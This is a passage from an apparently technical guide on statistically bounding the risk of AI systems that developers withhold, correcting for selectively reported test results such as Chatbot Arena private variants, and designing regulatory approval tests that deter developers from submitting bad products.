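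Γ rises quickly with the strength of the developer's private information. At the present release rate and a visible incident rate of 2%, a ρ of -0.3 corresponds to a Γ of about 3, a ρ of -0.6 to about 11, and a ρ of -0.9 to more than 60. But Γ does not require the distribution to be normal or to have any other particular shape.

An evaluator who is confident that the developer holds back its riskier systems can also use the released rate as the lower limit on the withheld rate, which makes the overall rate at least 2%. Commercial pressure could make this assumption wrong, as it could make ρ positive.

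The formula fails when the released systems have had no incidents, because p is then 0 and so is the highest withheld rate, however large Γ is. This matters for catastrophes, which an evaluator will rarely have seen. Using an upper confidence limit for p partly solves the problem. With no incidents among 500 systems, that limit is about 0.6%, and a Γ of 10 then permits a withheld rate of up to 5.7%.

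A limit on the average danger rate of the withheld systems also only loosely limits the rate in a subset of them. At Γ = 11, up to 92 of the 500 withheld systems could be dangerous, and all 92 could be among the 300 that a looser rule would add. The marginal rate could therefore be as high as 31%, although the true rate is 10%. If the evaluator also assumes that the developer would release its safer systems first, the marginal rate cannot exceed the withheld average, which is at most 18%.

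### Defending a value of Γ

The record of released systems contains no information about Γ, so the evaluator has to justify it from another source, such as expert judgement. People find probabilities easier to judge than odds ratios, so *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) starts from a plausible range for the hidden rate and converts it to Γ. If the visible rate is 10% and an expert puts the hidden rate between 5% and 20%, the smallest Γ that covers the range is 2.25. In the running example, an expert who thought that up to 20% of withheld systems were dangerous would need a Γ of about 12.

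Another approach is to treat a known variable as hidden and calculate the Γ it would create. Suppose a different developer has 500 chatbots with a 1% incident rate and 500 agents with a 9% rate, and releases 80% of the chatbots and 50% of the agents. An evaluator who ignored system type would see a rate of 4.1% among released systems, while the rate among withheld ones would be 6.7%. The odds ratio between withheld and released systems is only 1.7, even though the odds of an incident for agents are almost ten times those for chatbots. A hidden variable produces a large Γ only if it is strongly related to both release and risk.

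On this evidence, a Γ of 5 would look cautious, but it may still be too low, because developers seek private information specifically to judge risk. The results of an unpublished safety test could easily matter more to a release decision than anything in the public documentation.

Past cases in which hidden outcomes were later revealed are better evidence. Suppose a developer once let an evaluator test 50 randomly chosen withheld systems under realistic conditions, and 9 of them, or 18%, would have caused an incident. Combined with a 2% rate among released systems, this gives a Γ of about 11. Mansouri recommends allowing for sampling error in both rates. The 95% intervals run from about 9% to 31% for the withheld systems and from 1% to 3.7% for the released ones, so Γ would have to be about 47 to cover every combination. The overall rate could then be as high as 25%.

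The sample also has to be random. A developer that releases a system it first withheld presumably does so because its worries have faded, so the outcomes revealed by such releases would give too small an estimate of Γ for the systems it never released. Even a random sample reflects the developer's past behaviour, and Γ will rise if its private information improves.

If the evaluator still can't settle on a value of Γ, they can report the *breakdown value*, the Γ at which a conclusion stops being certain. For example, the claim that at most 5% of all candidates are dangerous holds up to a Γ of about 4.3. Readers who know the developer can then decide whether its withheld systems might be worse than this value allows.

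The E-value, which *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests for incident databases, serves a similar purpose for comparisons between two visible groups. If one group's incident rate is r times the other's, the E-value is r + √(r(r - 1)). In the earlier comparison, the incident rate was 10% for systems on limited release and 2% for those on general release, so r is 5 and the E-value is 9.5. To explain the whole gap, a hidden variable equally related to the type of release and to incidents would need a risk ratio of at least 9.5 with each. Hidden risk does explain the whole gap in the running example, even though such strong relationships sound implausible.

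### How well a risk score works on withheld systems

Evaluators may also want to know how accurate a safety test or risk score is. Its accuracy on released systems can be misleading, because the systems it misjudges most may be among those withheld. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) derives bounds on many measures of accuracy. The researcher states how far the outcome rate among cases with unobserved outcomes may lie above or below the rate among observed cases with the same recorded features. The bounds are the best and worst accuracy possible within those limits.

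Their limit multiplies probabilities instead of odds. In the running example, the probabilities are 18% and 2%, so the true value is 9 on their scale and about 11 on the odds scale. An evaluator who takes a limit from another study has to check which scale it uses.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third became loans, and 2.0% of those defaulted within five months. The rest had no outcome, because either the bank refused the loan or the applicant turned down the offer. The researchers assumed that these applicants were at least as likely to default as similar borrowers, and then varied how much more likely they could be.

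They first evaluated a credit score trained only on the funded loans. Among those loans, the score had a 64% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, compared with 50% for guessing. If the unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the figure for all applicants was between 58% and 71%.

Some findings held under more hidden risk than others. The score's mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. If the bank had funded only the safest third of applications, a new score that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default as similar borrowers would have changed the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

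Rambachan and colleagues can also replace Γ with a *proxy outcome*, a related outcome that is observed in every case. For loans, this might be default on a credit card, and for AI, it could be the result of a simulated deployment that the developer runs on every candidate. The key assumption is that the proxy matches the true outcome as often among hidden cases as among visible ones. Suppose that a simulation flags 20% of the withheld systems and that its result is correct for 95% of the released ones. The withheld incident rate must then be within 5 points of 20%, which puts the overall rate between 8.5% and 13.5%.

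That is far narrower than 1% to 51%, but assuming equal accuracy for released and withheld systems is risky when incidents are rare. A simulation that never flagged anything would be right for 98% of released systems but only 82% of withheld ones. An evaluator who assumed equal accuracy would conclude that at most 2% of the withheld systems were dangerous, when 18% were. Checking how many of the known incidents the simulation caught is a better test, although there are only 10 of them.

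### Comparing two rules when outcomes are missing

An evaluator can sometimes prove that one rule is better than another without learning how good either is. Suppose two safety tests label all 1,000 candidates as safe or dangerous. Test B makes 30 fewer mistakes than test A on the released systems, and the tests disagree on only 20 of the withheld ones. Even if A were right about all 20, B would still make 10 fewer mistakes overall. The other 480 withheld systems do not affect the comparison, because both tests give them the same labels.

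*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops this idea for algorithms that must be accurate for two groups of people and treat them similarly. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how equally the groups receive each decision. The method assumes that the present algorithm was right in every case where the outcome is missing, which is the assumption least favorable to any alternative. If another algorithm still does better, the method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

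Regulators could use such a result to require a better rule without first settling an argument about hidden risk. The paper is theoretical, and its software and applications are still in development. The method also requires some visible cases of every kind of system, including good and bad outcomes. This requirement may not be met, because developers may never have released agents with the strongest cybersecurity skills, and some kinds of released system may never have had an incident.

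### Trimming bounds

Worst-case bounds require an outcome with a minimum and a maximum (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023), and a severity score may have neither. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, David Lee (2008) avoids this requirement for the narrower question of whether a treatment changes an outcome when it also changes whose outcomes are visible.

Suppose that a developer adds a new safeguard to 1,000 randomly chosen candidates and leaves another 1,000 without it. The safeguard reassures its reviewers, so they release 800 of the first group and 500 of the second. In truth it has no effect on severity. But the released systems with the safeguard average -0.21 on the severity scale used earlier, and those without it average -0.48, so the safeguard seems to make systems more dangerous. Lee's method has three steps:

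1. Calculate what share of the larger released group is there only because of the treatment. This is (80% - 50%) / 80% = 37.5%, or 300 of the 800 systems.
2. Nobody knows which 300 they are, so try both extremes. Removing the 300 most severe leaves 500 systems with a mean of about -0.77, and removing the 300 least severe leaves a mean of about 0.35.
3. Subtract the other group's mean of -0.48 from each. The effect is between -0.29 and 0.83.

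The result applies only to systems that the developer would release with or without the safeguard. It leaves the overall risk of all candidates unknown.

The width of the range depends on the difference between the two release rates, not on how many systems the developer withholds. If the developer had released 520 systems with the safeguard and 500 without it, the range would have been about -0.06 to 0.10, although nearly half of the outcomes would still be missing.

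Lee used the method to study Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The government had chosen participants at random, but researchers could see wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Ninety weeks after the random draw, the estimated effect on wages was between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though 54% of wages were missing. After four years, Lee could rule out effects below -3.7% or above 11.2%. Worst-case bounds at that point ran from -75% to 80%.

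The gain in precision comes mainly from assuming monotonicity, which means that the treatment can change selection in only one direction. Here, if the developer would release a system without the safeguard, it must also be willing to release that system with the safeguard. The assumption would fail if the safeguard blocked a feature customers wanted and the developer therefore shelved some products. Lee calls the assumption fundamentally untestable from data on treatment, selection and outcomes alone. When the two release rates add up to more than 100%, as they do here, an alternative method by Zhang and Rubin gives bounds without this assumption, but they are wider.

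*Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (Lee and Liu, 2025) extends trimming to treatments with many levels, such as hours of safety testing. Lee and Liu assume that any case visible at the level with the fewest visible outcomes would also be visible at every other level. In Job Corps, they found that lengthening training from a week and a half to nine months raised log weekly earnings by at least 0.224 among people who would have had jobs however long they trained.

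### Errors in the worst tail

An average over all cases can hide the mistakes that matter most, so Mansouri bounds *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss in the worst part of a distribution, such as the worst 5% of cases. The loss here is a predictor's error, not the harm a system does.

Small differences in hidden risk can have a large effect in the tail. Suppose a test declares every candidate in the running example safe. It is wrong for 2% of the released systems, so 40% of its worst 5% of verdicts on them are wrong. It is wrong for 10% of all candidates, so all of its worst 5% of verdicts across candidates are wrong. The evaluator would put this last share between 30% and 59% at Γ = 2, and between 24% and 100% at Γ = 5.

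Mansouri tested the method on 53,367 loans from the American lending platform LendingClub, all with known repayment outcomes. He hid about 55% of the outcomes, choosing them so that the odds of default were three times as high among hidden loans as among similar visible ones. He did this 20 times and used the visible outcomes to evaluate three predictors of default.

When Mansouri set Γ too low, at 1, the method ranked the predictors in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. At the correct value of 3, it made no mistakes, but it could rank the predictors in only 37 of 60 comparisons for the worst 5% of cases and in none for the worst 10%. Even at the correct Γ, the estimated ranges contained the true tail error in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials for each predictor, until he widened them for sampling error.

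### Choosing which outcomes to recover

An evaluator who can obtain a few extra outcomes has to choose which ones. An *audit* deliberately obtains outcomes that the normal decision rule would leave unobserved. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how much uncertainty auditing each one would remove per unit of cost. A case ranks highly if Γ leaves a wide range for its chance of a bad outcome and the outcome would greatly affect the tail error.

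In the loan experiment, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median 61% of the ambiguity. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%. Choosing the loans whose outcomes were hardest to predict removed almost none, because a forecast near 50% has a similar error whether or not the borrower defaults.

These figures understate the value of a random audit because Mansouri's comparison keeps the original Γ limits on every outcome that remains hidden, ignoring what a random sample reveals about those outcomes. Suppose an evaluator in the running example audits a random 80 of the 500 withheld systems (16%) and finds that 14 are dangerous. If the evaluator treats the other 420 as completely unknown, the worst-case range narrows only from 50 percentage points to 42. But the sample also implies that between 10% and 28% of all withheld systems are dangerous, which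 puts the overall rate between 6% and 15%. Mansouri acknowledges that known randomisation can reveal more than his calculation assumes.

Targeting would not help in this example because the withheld systems all look alike. Targeting is more useful when the evaluator has detailed data on each candidate and cares about a particular kind of error.

Loans and AI systems also differ in whether the outcome already exists. Mansouri only had to look up whether the hidden loans had been repaid. For a withheld AI system, an auditor would have to create the outcome through a trial release or a simulated deployment, and the result might differ from that of a general release.

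### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

The main complaint about worst-case bounds, that they are too wide, is as old as the method. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar approach to missing survey answers in 1954, and that Cochran later dismissed the resulting values as too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes the same complaint about bounds on treatment effects, which often include zero and so don't show whether a treatment helps or harms. Likewise, a regulator who learns that between 1% and 51% of a developer's candidates are dangerous has little to act on.

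Manski replies that if a narrower answer does not come from data, it comes from assumptions. His "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Researchers have an incentive to ignore this because journals and the public reward definite answers.

The running example supports his point. Earlier, a straight line and three copulas fitted to the same two release rates gave overall incident rates from 7% to 15%, all within the worst-case range of 4% to 24%.

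But wide bounds can also hide what the data show. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled, but warns that two datasets can give the same bounds even when only one contains clear evidence of an effect for some part of the population. In the running example, if the backlog is a valid instrument, the data give an incident rate of 10% among the 300 marginal systems. An evaluator should publish this figure along with the range of 4% to 24% for all candidates, because it is more useful for a decision about those 300 systems.

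A wide range can still be useful. The looser rule's range of 4% to 24% would show that the developer exceeded a regulator's limit for all candidates if that limit were 3%, and stayed within it if it were 30%. Manski argues that when the limit falls inside the range, a decision maker can still choose sensibly by weighing the possible errors across the whole range, without assuming that any one value is true.

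## Correcting for tests that developers choose to report

The corrections so far deal with outcomes that are missing because a developer withheld a system. Developers can also use private information to choose which test results to publish, so a released system's scores can be misleading too.

Suppose a developer tests N equally risky variants of a model and reports only the safest-looking result. Each result is the true risk plus a random error, and the developer has picked the most flattering error. If the errors are independent and normal, the chance that all N of them lie below x is Φ(x)^N. The slope of that curve, NΦ(x)^(N-1)φ(x), is the density of the largest error, and averaging x over this density gives the expected inflation:

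| Variants tested | Expected inflation, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Going from 10 variants to 100 adds only about one standard error to the inflation. Quadrupling the number of independent test questions would halve the inflation, because the test would be more precise.

In the running example, severity averages 0 across the 1,000 candidates, and a system above 1.28 causes an incident. Suppose a safety test measures severity with a standard error of 0.5, and the developer reports only the lowest of ten results. The reported severity will be 0.77 too low on average, so a system at the danger threshold of 1.28 would typically appear as 0.51.

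### Correcting when the number of variants is known

An evaluator who knows that N is 10 can correct the reported severity by adding 1.54 standard errors, which changes -0.77 to 0. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 2.80 standard errors above the reported severity, or from -0.52 to 0.63. An evaluator who mistook the report for the result of a single test would calculate an interval from -1.75 to 0.21.

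Adding back the full 1.54 is too much if the variants really differ, because the winner is then partly better and partly lucky. If the variants' true severities had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the test's error, the winner would score about 1.09 below the variants' average, but only half of that gap would be luck. The full correction is also too large if every variant answered the same questions, since an easy set of questions lowers every variant's score by the same amount. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be half as large.

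With all ten results, the evaluator can estimate how much the variants actually differ by comparing the spread of their scores with the test's known error. It is easier to test the chosen variant again on new questions. The developer did not use the new results to choose the variant, so the choice does not inflate its new score.

### When the number is unknown

An evaluator who does not know N can calculate how large N would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a regulator requires a severity below 0.25 and the developer reports -0.77. The corrected estimate stays below the limit until N reaches about 30. If the developer could easily have tried 30 variants, the evaluator should ask for a new test.

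Outsiders can sometimes count the variants themselves. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), written partly by staff of Cohere, a developer with models on the site, attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. The researchers collected 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. The counts are approximate because the models' answers can be wrong.

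### How much private testing raised scores

The site let developers test several variants privately and publish a score only for the one they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different figures for the simulated effect of this practice, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and appendix. By the formula above, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants' scores, and the second about 27.

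LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Luck alone would produce a similar gain. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best score among 50 identical variants would be inflated by about 14 points, and the best among ten by about 10.

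Gains of 50 or 100 points therefore require variants whose true scores differ. If those scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of 50 variants would score about 47 points above the average, of which about 43 would be real and 4 would be luck. LMArena similarly argues that large gains have to come from better models and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

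But a variant can do better on Chatbot Arena without being better at much else. The researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of data from the site. On ArenaHard, 500 questions drawn from the site, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with none of this data to 49.9% with the largest share. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that another AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes. An evaluator of risk should still be wary of a safety score that a developer used to choose between variants, because the chosen variant may be safer only on that test.

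The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the live site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can still benefit from noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that noise alone would produce only about one time in 35.

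Private testing can also leave the public with a score for a different model from the one released. LMArena said the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was one Meta had customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly released version to the site.

The site, now called Arena, still allows developers to test several variants. It shares the results privately and marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. These rules appear in both Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* and its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* of 30 April 2026. New votes reduce the inflation, but if the old ones still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave 60% of the inflation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had called for a cap on variants,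 publication of their number and a ban on withdrawing scores, but neither set of rules includes these measures.

### Benchmarks that developers report and those they do not

A developer can also test one model on many benchmarks and publish only the favorable scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of this. The research group Epoch AI led the work, and Google DeepMind funded it and contributed two of the five authors. The paper's statistical model places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, so it can estimate a model's capability from any reasonably large set of scores.

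Ho and colleagues compared estimates of models' capabilities from nine recent benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a result with estimates from ten on which none had. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first set, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the leading developers' recent pace. When the researchers divided the benchmarks at random instead, gaps at least that large were common, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimised for benchmarks or reported them strategically.

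This is weak evidence that developers report honestly. The gap would have been significant only if it were roughly one and a half to two times as large. The comparison also doesn't cover the practice on Chatbot Arena, because a database of published models leaves out the variants that a developer tested and discarded. It could miss a developer that chose different benchmarks for each new model, since a benchmark counted as reported if any of the eight had ever used it.

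### What silence reveals

When a developer publishes no result, an evaluator may suspect that the result was bad. Economists have formalized this argument. Suppose that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that every developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all developers kept quiet, outsiders would assume an average score of 50, so developers with scores above 50 would publish. The remaining developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain from publishing.

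Economists call this process unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is often incomplete in practice, because sellers can delay bad news, bury it or make a product hard to understand.

The argument also fails if outsiders cannot tell whether a developer ran the test. Suppose that only half of the developers ran it, for reasons unrelated to safety. A silent developer may then be untested, so outsiders assume a better score than the worst. Unravelling stops at a score of 41, the average among all silent developers, tested or not. A developer that scored 5 can therefore stay silent, and outsiders will treat it as if it had scored 41.

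In the running example, suppose that a test identifies dangerous systems perfectly, and that the developer publishes every pass and no failures. The meaning of silence then depends on how many of the 1,000 candidates it tested:

| Share tested | Systems with no published result | Share of these that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 90% | 190 | 53% |
| 60% | 460 | 22% |
| 20% | 820 | 12% |

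The table assumes that the developer chose at random which systems to test. An evaluator could not use these figures if the developer avoided testing systems it was worried about, or did not apply for required approval.

The missing safety results in Staufer and colleagues' agent index are also hard to interpret because readers don't know which developers ran the tests. If there were public proof that a developer had run a test, readers could again learn something from its decision to withhold the score.

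### Estimating the chance of publication

An evaluator who has many published results can estimate how strongly a test's publication depends on its result. Andrews and Kasy (2019) developed methods for this in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, a study of academic research. They describe selection with a function p(z), the probability that a study is published if its estimate is z standard errors from zero. From published results alone, an evaluator can estimate only relative probabilities, such as how much more likely a significant result is to be published than an insignificant one.

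Andrews and Kasy's first method uses replications. If a second team repeats each study with equal precision and publication does not depend on results, the original estimate should be higher than the replication about as often as it is lower. If instead the originals cluster just above the threshold for significance while the replications fall on both sides, the imbalance shows how much p(z), the probability of publication, jumps at the threshold. For laboratory experiments in economics, they estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

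The second method uses studies of different sizes instead of replications. It assumes that true effects are unrelated to a study's size, so small studies should find the same effects as large ones on average, but with more scatter. A shortage of insignificant results among the small studies then indicates selective reporting. The assumption could fail for AI if developers test their most worrying models most thoroughly.

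Once the evaluator has p(z), they can use it to correct a single result. Suppose developers always publish significant safety improvements but publish other results only 10% of the time, and one developer reports an improvement of 2.2 standard errors. The evaluator finds the true effect for which half of all published results would be below 2.2. That effect is about 1.1 standard errors, half the reported figure. The corrected 95% interval runs from -0.6 to 3.8. It now includes zero, so the new model may be no safer than the old one.

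Antidepressant trials offer a rare chance to see what such a correction has to recover. Drug companies had registered their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, could compare the agency's reviews with the journals:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
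|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the agency's data. A model of publication could have adjusted for the 22 unpublished negative or questionable trials. It would have done much less to correct for the 11 that were published as positive, because it treats the published numbers as correct. Turner and colleagues needed the original records for those 11.

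AI evaluation has few of the replications that the first method requires. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected public results for 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and found that 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. That party was often an independent tester. Developers were the sole source for 0.8% of pairs on safety benchmarks and 15.1% on benchmarks that test agents.

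Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure. Selective reporting could explain some of these differences, but so could different test settings. Reuel and colleagues found that, in the 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers had supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Howe's Heckman fits to benchmark results were unstable, which suggests that more elaborate statistics cannot make up for such limited data.

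### What to ask a developer for

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by requesting the following records:

- A register of planned tests, filed before the developer runs them. Each entry should state the model, the questions or their source, the measure of risk and the planned number of trials. The developer then cannot switch to a more flattering measure without leaving a trace.
- The number of variants tested, including those it abandoned, and proof of which one it released. The evaluator needs this number to correct a best-of-N result.
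- Every result, with its standard error and test settings. The evaluator can then work out how much the variants differed, and can tell a bad result from a missing test.

Such registers are almost unknown in AI. Reuel and colleagues' records of 635 benchmarks include a field for a link to a register, and it is empty for every benchmark. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 are an exception.

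A register can still omit tests that the developer ran on its own computers. Outside testing services could help by supplying logs of which variants they tested. As another safeguard, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Strategic Evaluation* that the evaluator draw some tests at random and not reveal them in advance. They prove that this can give developers a reason to improve on a wider range of tasks than a fixed public list would. But developers learn the evaluator's habits over repeated rounds, so the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task.

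## Approval rules that account for who applies

The corrections so far start from decisions that developers have already made. A regulator with the power to approve or block releases can instead announce a test and a pass mark before developers decide whether to apply. Each developer knows more about its product than the regulator does. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, study how to set such a rule so that developers with bad products choose not to apply. Their main example is FDA drug approval.

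### The deterrence calculation

Suppose a test costs the applicant $10 million. It passes 80% of good products and 5% of bad ones, so its *false-pass rate* is 5%. A developer that knows its product is bad will apply only if

false-pass rate × reward > cost of the test

where the reward is what approval is worth to the developer. The break-even reward is $10 million / 5% = $200 million.

The share of approved products that are bad can depend greatly on whether developers of bad products apply. Bates and colleagues give an example with 20 bad products for every good one. If all the developers apply, five bad products pass for every four good ones, so 56% of approved products are bad.

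| Reward | False-pass rate | Bad applicant's expected reward | Applies? | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 5% | $7.5 million | No | 0% |
| $1 billion | 5% | $50 million | Yes | 56% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | $5 million | No | 0% |

The first two rows use the same test. An evaluator who knew the test's error rates but not the stakes could not tell whether none of the approved products were bad or most of them were.

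The 56% also depends on how many bad products there are. In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 candidates are dangerous. If the developer submitted them all, the test would pass about 5 dangerous systems and 720 safe ones, so 0.7% of approvals would be dangerous. But a large reward gives developers a reason to submit products they would otherwise abandon. Bates and colleagues note that the supply of abandoned drug candidates seems almost infinite, and variants of an AI model are probably much cheaper to produce than drug candidates.

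### Good products that a strict rule keeps out

A very strict rule would deter every bad applicant but also discourage good ones. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count both the bad products that are approved and the good ones that are not. In their model, products vary continuously in quality, and developers choose whether to apply and how large a trial to run. For any pass mark, developers apply only if their product's quality is above a *participation threshold*. Loosening the pass mark lowers this threshold.

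At one critical pass mark, the participation threshold equals the minimum quality that the regulator wants to accept. The two error rates behave differently on either side of it:

| Pass mark | Bad products approved | Good products not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter than critical | None, because none apply | Falls or stays level as the rule loosens |
| Looser than critical | Rises or stays level as the rule loosens | Falls or stays level as the rule loosens |

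A regulator therefore gains nothing by being stricter than the critical value. How much looser it should be depends on how it weighs the two errors.

A regulator that looked only at applicants could wrongly conclude that a looser rule was rejecting more good products. When the rule loosens, developers with barely acceptable products start to apply, and many of them fail. The failure rate among good applicants can then rise even though more good products win approval overall. In one of Hossain and colleagues' simulations, this rate first rose and then fell as the rule loosened.

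### What drug approvals suggest

Bates and colleagues applied the deterrence calculation to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows the expected profit from submitting a drug that the company knows to be useless:

| Evidence required | Chance of approval | Drug worth $1 billion | Drug worth $10 billion | Drug worth $100 billion |
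|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | -$49 million | -$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter pass mark | 0.5% | -$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.9% | -$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The third version is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which make cheating less attractive.

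Hossain and colleagues reach a more relaxed conclusion. Using public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, they find that the usual pass mark, a p-value of 0.05, is close to the critical value for a drug with roughly the median revenue in its class. For a cancer drug earning about $5 billion, the critical value is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the usual rule may keep out effective drugs with modest sales. In an earlier analysis that Bates and colleagues cite, Tetenov put the limit for an average drug at 15%.

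Much of the disagreement is about which costs to count. Hossain and colleagues include research and development, with a median fixed cost of about $650 million for cancer drugs. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to develop a drug. A company that already has a doubtful drug has spent most of this money, so only the remaining cost of the trials can deter it. The same is true of an AI developer that has finished training a model. If testing cost another $10 million and approval were worth $10 billion, the false-pass rate would have to be below 0.1% to deter the developer, however much the training had cost.

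### Developers who are unsure of their own risk

So far, the deterrence calculation has assumed that developers know whether their products are bad. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, allow them to be uncertain. If a developer believes its product is bad with probability q, its chance of passing the test above is 0.05q + 0.8(1 - q). With a reward of $150 million, applying is worthwhile for any q up to 97.8%.

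The rule therefore deters only developers that are almost certain their product is bad. If every applicant had a q of 97.8%, 73% of the approved products would be bad. Shi and colleagues prove that this is the highest possible share.

Earlier work gives a limit that is easier to use. The bad share of approvals is at most the false-pass rate times the reward, divided by the cost. To keep that share below 10% at a reward of $150 million, the regulator needs a false-pass rate of about 0.7%, whereas a rate of 6.7% would be enough to deter developers that are certain their products are bad. A 10% limit is appropriate if approving a bad product does nine times as much harm as approving a good one does good.

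In the running example, the developer would apply for every system, since even the one it likes least has only about an 80% chance of being dangerous. Of the 200 systems that it withholds under both rules, 60 are dangerous. The test would pass about 3 of those and 112 of the safe ones. The dangerous share would fall from 30% to 2.6% because of the test's accuracy, not deterrence.

Companies are easier to deter if they dislike risk, or if they would earn less from a bad product even if it were approved. The regulator can use a looser pass mark in either case. But if it underestimates how much companies dislike risk, it may set a pass mark so strict that nobody applies.

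### Letting developers choose their test

A regulator can also learn what developers believe by offering several tests at different prices. Suppose approval is worth $150 million and there are two options:

| Test | Price | Bad products passed | Good products passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $10 million | 1% | 50% |
| Loose | $40 million | 5% | 80% |

A confident developer, which believes its system has a 10% chance of being bad, would pass the strict test 45% of the time and the loose one 72.5% of the time. The difference is worth about $41 million to it, so it pays the extra $30 million for the loose test. A doubtful developer, which believes its system has a 50% chance of being bad, would gain only about $25 million from the loose test, so it chooses the strict one. As a result, 0.7% of the confident developer's approved systems are bad, compared with 2% of the doubtful developer's.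 If the doubtful developer had taken the loose test, 5.9% of its approved systems would have been bad.

Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, prove that a regulator with full control over pass marks, prices and rewards can always design such a menu. Each developer then chooses the test the regulator would have picked for it if the regulator had known the developer's belief. The menu can cost hardly more than a single test. If the market fixes the reward, as it usually would for AI, the regulator can still charge more for looser tests, but it cannot tell developers apart at the loosest pass marks.

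The developer's choice of test is useful to an evaluator because it reveals a belief that was previously private. Part of the selection on unobservables then becomes selection on observables, and the evaluator could compare incident rates among systems whose developers chose the same test.

However, the menu reveals only how likely the developer thinks it is to pass. A developer that knows of a danger the test does not measure will be as confident of passing as one with a safe system. The regulator also cannot use the menu to tell a well-informed developer from an overconfident one. Shi and colleagues assume that each developer's belief is a single number and that the regulator knows how often good products pass each test. Both assumptions may not hold for a new kind of AI system.

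### Rewards that grow with the evidence

Regulators often do not know what approval is worth to an applicant. Bates and colleagues suggest capping the applicant's profit according to the strength of its evidence, measured by an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 for bad products. If the regulator sets the cap at the cost of the test times the e-value, the cap for a bad product averages at most the test's $10 million cost, so its applicant cannot expect to gain however large the market is.

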